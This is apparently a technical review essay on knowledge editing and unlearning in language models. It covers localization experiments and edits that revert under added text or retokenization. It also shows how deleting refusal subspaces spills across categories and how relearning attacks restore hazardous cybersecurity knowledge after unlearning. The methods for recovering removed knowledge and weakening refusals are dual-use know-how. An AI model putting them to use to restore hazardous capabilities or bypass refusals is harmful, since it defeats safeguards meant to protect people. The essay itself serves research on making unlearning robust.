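In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge about the fictional authors in TOFU by changing the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. For each of three existing localization methods, they unlearned the forget set by changing only the 10% of vectors that the method ranked highest. Changing a random 10% gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three.

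Their controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Train all of a model's weights on the retain set.
2. Choose 10% of the neuron vectors at random and train only those on the forget set. Whatever the model learns about the forget set must then be in these target vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only the target vectors and once by changing only a different random 10%.

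Each score below is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, averaged over five runs (higher is better). WGA, NPO and DPO change the model's output probabilities, while RMU scrambles its activations on the forget set.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B: target vectors | Llama 3.1 8B: other vectors | OLMo 2 7B: target vectors | OLMo 2 7B: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
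| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the target vectors made no measurable difference (every p-value was above 0.3). Lee and colleagues then trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Changing the other vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the target vectors. Evidently, many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

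Both sets of vectors were spread across the whole model, so the experiment compares neurons within the same layers and doesn't conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding about which stage of recall to edit. The experiment also measures only the model's outputs, so unlearning in the target vectors could still be harder to reverse than unlearning in the other set.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from knowing where knowledge is stored. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, mixed with ordinary text. They split the people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set. Each group's details could change only its own 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights, while the ordinary text could change any weight.

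Boglioni and colleagues measured how well an unlearning method finds the right weights by the probability that a random weight from the forget region scores higher for change than a random weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, although it made the model forget well. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a gradient-based localization method, did no better at finding the weights. Boglioni and colleagues then gave the true location to a simple method that raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set, and changes only the forget region. With this method, the model forgot slightly more than with SimNPO, kept more of the retained details and lost less general ability. It also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's details. For phone numbers and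 driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant to leakage.

The results probably disagree partly because the two groups stored the knowledge to be kept differently. *LACUNA* puts the retained people's details in separate weights, so a method confined to the forget region can't overwrite those details directly. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights, including the target vectors. Ordinary training doesn't separate facts by weight either, so their setup is closer to a normal model in this respect.

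The comparison in *LACUNA* also changes two things at once, location and training objective, because the method given the true location uses a different objective from SimNPO. Applying that method's objective to a random region of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did with their own objective, would isolate the value of location. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store knowledge in very localized places. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that its location is known from the start.

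### Old answers that survive an edit

An edited model can pass the standard tests and still give the old answer when text is added before the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this *superficial editing*. They added text that mentioned the old answer and counted how often the edited model went back to it. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT all scored 100% on efficacy, but when the added text was an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the model went back to that answer in 73%, 55% and 53% of cases respectively. When the added text was a question, the figures were between 34% and 39%.

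These figures don't measure how often edits fail in general. Xie and colleagues built the test set by keeping cases in which an edited model had gone back to its old answer, so a high failure rate was likely.

They also looked for the cause inside the model. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers but didn't bring back the old one. Certain attention heads later wrote the old answer to the last token of the prompt. ROME and MEMIT, the editors they studied most closely, change only MLP weights and leave these heads unchanged.

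A head's output is W x, where x is its input and W is its output matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this into separate directions:

W x = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

The old answer was concentrated in a few of the directions uᵢ. In one head in layer 24, the 5% of directions that mattered most were enough to put the old answer among the top five decoded tokens 51% of the time, compared with 6% for the new answer. In Llama edited with ROME, interventions on the heads changed the answers' probabilities as follows:

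| Intervention | Old answer, before and after | New answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most important 5% of directions | 61% → 53% | 16% → 20% |
| Remove the most important 10% of directions | 61% → 49% | 16% → 23% |
| Remove the heads entirely | 57% → 36% | 16% → 21% |

The heads explain only part of the failure, because the old answer remains more likely than the new one even without them. They may hold knowledge that the edit missed, but they could also be copying the old answer from the added text, which names it. Replacing the old answer in that text with a third answer would help to separate these explanations, because a head that copies should promote the third answer just as strongly.

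An edited model can return to its original answer when the same words are divided into tokens differently. A string of text usually has many possible divisions, although a model's tokenizer always picks the same one. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that 38.6% of alternative divisions brought back the original answer, across five models and six editing and unlearning methods. A different division can change the subject's key, and a weight change computed for one key may only partly apply to another. Extending the edits to cover the alternatives suppressed more of the old answers but also changed more neighbouring knowledge. SUIT's key constraint made the opposite trade-off, protecting neighbouring facts but making edits less effective on paraphrases.

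### Overlap and spillover

Editing one piece of knowledge should have larger side effects on neighbouring knowledge when their subspaces share directions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviours, mainly the refusal of five kinds of request, such as requests that are harmful or infringe copyright. It represented each kind by a plane in activation space.

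Their measure of overlap uses *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair. For two planes,

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Suppose one plane contains the first and second axes and the other contains the first and third. They share the first axis, so θ₁ is 0 degrees. Their remaining directions are perpendicular, so θ₂ is 90 degrees. The overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

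Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed two directions that tracked the model's decision to refuse or comply, because all kinds of refusal share them. They then deleted one category's plane from the activations and measured the change in the log-odds of refusing:

| Model | Average overlap | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
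| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 |

Deleting one category's plane affected the other categories almost as much as its own. Deleting random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the effect on other categories isn't simply due to removing two dimensions.

The measured overlap explains only part of this. Gemma has the lowest overlap of the three, yet its spillover is 94% as large as the intended effect. This is probably because Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions before measuring overlap, but the planes they deleted still contained them. Deleting any of those planes would then weaken the decision to refuse in general. Among larger models, the correlation between overlap and spillover was 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern.

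Overlap between two planes is the same in both directions, so it also can't explain why spillover is asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but deleting the planes for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues found that deleting planes closer to the decision directions generally caused more spillover, and the largest effects occurred when overlap was also high.

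For example, suppose the model's decision depends only on the first of two coordinates, and two behaviours have activations a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 0.36. Deleting a's direction from b leaves (0, 0.8), which removes b's entire contribution to the decision. Deleting b's direction from a leaves (0.64, −0.48), which removes only 36% of a's contribution.

Sharma and colleagues didn't test facts, but ROME's formula implies a similar asymmetry. In the earlier two-neuron example, where other text mostly used the first neuron, editing the fact with key (1, 1) by an amount r changed the value for the key (1, 0) by only 0.01 r. Editing the fact with key (1, 0) instead changes the value for (1, 1) by the full r, because ROME has to use the first neuron. This asymmetry arises even though the angle between the keys is the same. A fact whose key lies entirely in common directions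 is therefore hard to edit precisely, no matter how accurately it has been located.

### Can any weight edit stay local?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that weight edits can do widespread damage even when each change is small. Their argument concerns the weak directions of a layer's activations. If σ is the singular value of a direction over n centred activations, their typical size along it is σ/√n. When an edit moves an activation by c along that direction, the relative change is

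R = |c| / (σ/√n)

Suppose an edit moves an activation by 0.01 along each of two directions. If activations typically have size 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second, the relative changes are 0.01 and 10. After T edits that make the same shift, both relative changes are T times as large. Ren and colleagues add that weak directions, like the second, rotate quickly as edits accumulate, which may make the damage worse.

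A large relative change isn't necessarily harmful. If the next layer weights both directions equally, both changes affect its output by the same amount. The change does damage only if later layers are unusually sensitive to the weak direction, which the theorem doesn't establish. Ren and colleagues accept that the theorem concerns relative size, not importance, and they call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. Their most extreme ratios may also reflect rounding error. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest singular value was 57 million times smaller than the largest, a gap too wide for single-precision arithmetic to resolve reliably.

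The measurements partly support this. As ROME made more edits, larger relative changes accompanied worse performance on all four of the paper's measures (correlations of −0.86 to −0.91). But the changes could grow and performance could fall with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

Ren and colleagues also compared weight edits with SCR, a method that retrieves new facts as text and adds them to the prompt. They made successive ZsRE edits to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

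| Method | New answer given | Unrelated questions | Reasoning from the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit kept the model's mathematical reasoning close to its original level after 100 edits, so weight edits don't always cause a general collapse. But AlphaEdit roughly halved the model's score on unrelated questions, while retrieval left that score unchanged. Retrieval makes each answer slower, and it can update knowledge but not remove it, because the old fact stays in the weights.

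## Does removed knowledge come back, and does geometry explain it?

Knowledge that unlearning appears to remove usually comes back. When researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, it tends to regain others that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Geometry partly explains this. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes directions that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts restores the rest. Methods that avoid those directions are much harder to reverse, but the theory behind them relies on strong assumptions, and failing to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone.

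### The relearning test

A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced a form of relearning test that helps to tell these apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) only if the final weights would look no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

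I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test approximates it:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
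4. Measure its accuracy on V.

The facts in T and V are independent, so fine-tuning on T can't teach the model V. If fine-tuning on T restores accuracy on V, the model must still have contained the facts in V. The test works because unlearning usually hides both sets in the same way, so undoing the effect on T also undoes it on V.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with the dates of historical events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU (which scrambles activations on the forget set), and training on wrong answers, at settings that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from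 pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate. If the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions, random guessing scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 53%, which is 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge still came back.

Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then unlearned them. Their results suggest that testing unlearning on knowledge taught by fine-tuning may overestimate how well it lasts. TOFU results therefore call for caution, because models learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning.

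Other tests are harder to interpret or can miss hidden knowledge. Some researchers count the fine-tuning steps a model needs to relearn the forgotten facts themselves, but there is no clear baseline for how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Linear classifiers can fail to find the answers in the activations of a model after unlearning with RMU, even though adversarial prompts can still make the model give them.

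### What unlearned models still contain

Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other groups had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports the main figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual test, in which the model picks A, B, C or D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

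The unlearning methods seem to hide answers in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that look most successful on the usual test work this way. In other models, including those unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it. In these models, neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and in one case hundreds of times as active.

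In several models, unlearning suppressed some of the right answers through changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted activations on cybersecurity questions along a common direction. With that shift, the models ranked the right answer first on 32 to 47% of questions, compared with 72 to 84% without it.

Such small changes are unlikely to have erased a whole field of knowledge. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact in 15 of 18 cases, according to 新智元. A few dozen neurons that affect many answers probably work more like a switch. The nine models that failed the ranking test may also still have the knowledge, since a trigger that disrupts the computation could also disrupt the ranking.

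In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft found that adversarial prompts still drew out details about fictional authors that unlearning was meant to remove. These details appeared in 73 to 84% of responses from unlearned models, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. This supports the conclusion that knowledge remains after unlearning, but the study tested behaviour, not geometry, so it doesn't show why.

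### Why unlearning one fact disturbs others

If unlearning suppresses many facts through one shared change, retraining on a few of them could restore the rest. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning creates shared changes because there are many ways to make an answer less likely. To make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", a model could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the rule that an answer follows "is". Losing either of the last two would also damage other facts, and the model could relearn either from an attacker's training data.

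Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that unlearning different facts would produce in Llama 3.2 1B. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only about 0.1 with the changes for unrelated facts, such as that diamond contains carbon.

The reason is that the update to a weight matrix for one token is proportional to the outer product gaᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. The cosine similarity between two such updates is

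cos(gaᵀ, g′a′ᵀ) = cos(g, g′) · cos(a, a′)

A similarity of 0.84 therefore means that the activations and the gradients must each be at least that similar. Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for France and (10, 0, 1) for Spain. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, almost entirely because of the first entry. If we remove that entry, the two activations are perpendicular, and an update for France no longer affects Spain.

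### CIR: removing common components before each update

CIR applies this idea with directions instead of single entries. For each MLP matrix it trains, it computes the mean and the principal components of the activations and gradients on the forget text. Before every update, it removes the mean direction and the top 24 components from the activation, and the mean direction and the top 36 components from the gradient. It then computes the update from what is left:

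ΔW ∝ (P_g g)(P_a a)ᵀ

where P_a and P_g are the two projections. CIR recomputes the components after each pass through the data, because they drift. Like SUIT's key constraint in knowledge editing, it assumes that what many examples share isn't specific to the target. But the components come from the forget text itself, so they can include vocabulary common to a whole hazardous subject.

Another option is to block changes to individual weights that affect other facts. Sondej and Yang compared this with blocking whole rows and columns, which correspond to entries of g and a. When they blocked individual weights, the unwanted effect on the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Blocking rows and columns reduced this to 5%. Projection goes further because, under superposition, one entry can carry both relevant and irrelevant features.

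CIR works with different training losses. *MLP Breaking* was the most successful in these experiments. It penalises any positive inner product between an MLP's current output and its original output, so training turns the outputs on forget text until they are perpendicular to the original ones.

CIR depends on the target being rarer than its background. This suits facts, but Sondej and Yang expect it to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common across many texts. Their experiments also covered only a few hundred facts, with three simple sentences for each, which is far less than removing a whole hazardous field would require.

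### Do changes along dominant components reverse faster?

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured what unlearning and relearning do to each principal component of the MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. If h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, the recovery along component v_k is

recovery_k = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

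A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change, and 0 means that the change remained. Unlearning mostly moved the dominant components, which have the highest variance. Recovery was often above 90% along these components and much lower along the minor ones. The pattern was similar for several unlearning losses and when LoRA replaced full fine-tuning.

Their theory predicts that

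recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c s_k² T)

where s_k² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cT = 0.05, a component with variance 100 recovers by 1 − exp(−5), or 99%, and one with variance 1 recovers by 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%. By this formula, the second component would also reach 99% after 100 times as many steps. The formula therefore predicts slower recovery, not permanent removal.

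This led them to *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), which removes the mean direction and the top principal components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has little effect on them. CIR filters the weight update and leaves the loss unchanged, so the two methods can be combined.

Two features of the measurements make the contrast between dominant and minor components less certain. First, unlearning barely moves the minor components, so the denominator of their recovery ratio is near zero, and a small unrelated change can alter the ratio greatly. Second, Xiao and colleagues recorded activations at every token position. If these include the very large first-token vectors that many models produce, a few components could account for most of the variance for reasons unrelated to the forgotten knowledge.

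### What the recovery formula assumes

For a single linear layer, the formula follows from gradient descent. Suppose unlearning has changed the layer's weight matrix by E, and relearning minimises half the average squared length of Ea over input activations a with mean zero and covariance Σ. The gradient is EΣ, so each step of size η multiplies the part of E that acts on component v_k by 1 − ηs_k². After T steps, about exp(−ηs_k²T) of that part remains, and relearning has undone the rest. High-variance directions recover fastest because they contribute most to the error.

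This derivation describes recovery in the weights applied to the layer's inputs, and s_k² is the variance of those inputs. Xiao and colleagues instead apply the formula to activations throughout a deep network, which requires further assumptions.

They assume that training changes the weights so little that the activations respond linearly. They also assume that an update computed on one text moves the activations for other texts by the same amount, in proportion to the gradient. The second assumption can't hold across all text, because unlearning a cybersecurity fact would then shift the activations for a recipe just as much, and selective unlearning would be impossible.

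These assumptions alone don't make recovery depend on variance. If relearning only pulled each activation back towards its original value, all components would recover at the same rate. The formula also requires the relearning loss to be more sensitive to components with higher variance. That may often be true, but the example of shared and task variance showed that a direction with little variance can still determine the answer.

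Finally, the attacker's text must have nearly the same dominant components as the forgotten text. The relearning test ensures this by drawing T and V from the same set of questions, but an attacker with less similar data might recover less.

Xiao and colleagues present the linear theory as an approximation and expect its qualitative conclusions to survive moderate departures from it. They also give a separate argument for why longer training might not restore the minor components. If related texts share a fraction ρ of a component's variance, the signal-to-noise ratio of the relearning gradient along it is roughly

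√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

where B is the number of examples per batch. With 32 examples, the ratio is 17 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.6 for ρ = 0.01. Gradients along the second component mostly cancel, because each example pulls in a different direction. But the ratio grows with the amount of data, so only a component with no shared variance at all would be fully protected.

### How much recovery do CIR and MCU prevent?

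Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with a filtered set of 203 WMDP cybersecurity questions. They unlearned all the facts, fine-tuned on 80% of them and tested on the rest. Accuracy here means the average probability of the right answer:

| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
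| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

After MLP Breaking alone, relearning restored 94% of the original model's advantage over guessing, compared with 37% with CIR and 20% with CIR and MCU. These percentages are approximate because Xiao and colleagues didn't give the original model the same fine-tuning. In their biology experiment, a model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 69.0% accuracy after relearning, above the original model's 64.0%, so fine-tuning can raise accuracy for reasons other than restoring removed knowledge.

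Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing. In Sondej and Yang's cybersecurity experiment, relearning raised accuracy on 21 of 28 questions. The right answer was the longest option in about half of those 21, but in only one of the other seven.

CIR provides most of the improvement, while MCU alone changes little (55.8% to 52.0%). Across two unlearning losses and three question sets, MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by about 1 to 4 points in five of the six cases and by 9 points in the other. If slow recovery along minor output components were the main source of protection, MCU alone should have helped more.

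A likely reason is that MCU doesn't filter the activations that enter a weight matrix. In the earlier example, an update for France that uses the full input (10, 1, 0) changes the output for Spain's input, (10, 0, 1), by almost as much as it changes the output for France, even if it writes only along minor output components. Fine-tuning on Spain can then undo the update for France. CIR avoids this by removing the shared part of the input.

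When added to CIR, MCU helps more consistently, lowering accuracy after relearning by 3 to 9 points in all six cases. With MLP Breaking and CIR, it also lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 30.3% to 24.3% in Gemma 2 9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% in Qwen3 8B. Differences in accuracy before relearning don't explain the gain. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning (23.6% and 23.9%), and relearning raised it to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

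The best evidence that the dominant components matter is a control experiment in which Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from the activations used in the loss and varied which ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the top directions, 36.9% when they removed middle-ranked ones and 37.6% when they removed random ones. CIR alone gave 37.2%, so only removing the top directions made a clear difference.

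The size of MCU's benefit is less certain. The held-out set has only about 41 cybersecurity questions, so the 5.6-point gain over CIR amounts to about two questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of removed directions partly for low accuracy after relearning, which favours MCU. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 36.7% with two directions removed, worse than the 29.7% for CIR alone, but 24.3% with four removed. The theory doesn't explain such a large change.

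*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) can also improve CIR, although it doesn't distinguish between dominant and minor components. It searches for weights at which small changes don't undo the training. CIR with SAM, in the last row of the table, gave the lowest cybersecurity accuracy after relearning, but CIR with MCU did better on biology (26.4% against 31.4%) and historical dates (30.9% against 36.9%).

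The results also complicate Sondej and Yang's claim that general damage determines whether unlearning lasts. In 50 of their own runs, relearning reversed only the unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They found that threshold by trial and error, and it doesn't seem to hold generally. In the experiment on dates, RMU with CIR and MCU raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, but relearning raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.7%.

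### Can a model hide each fact separately?

The relearning test detects hidden knowledge only when the same mechanism hides the facts in both T and V. Suppose a layer stores each fact's answer as a vector, and unlearning reverses the sign of every vector. If one switch controls all the signs, fine-tuning on T can reset it, which also restores the answers for V. But if each fact has its own switch, fine-tuning on T resets only the switches for T, so accuracy on V stays low even though every answer is still in the weights.

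This matters most for CIR and MCU, because they deliberately avoid directions that facts share. Their low accuracy after relearning is consistent with either removing the facts or hiding each one separately. MLP Breaking acts mainly on the outputs of selected MLPs, so other paths through the model could also preserve a fact.

Xiao and colleagues tried a stronger attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. After the attack, accuracy on V was 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 35.8% for MLP Breaking with CIR, and 28.7% when they added MCU. The attack still uses only T, so it would also miss facts with separate switches. They didn't test MCU against adversarial prompts or against quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and sometimes brings back unlearned knowledge.
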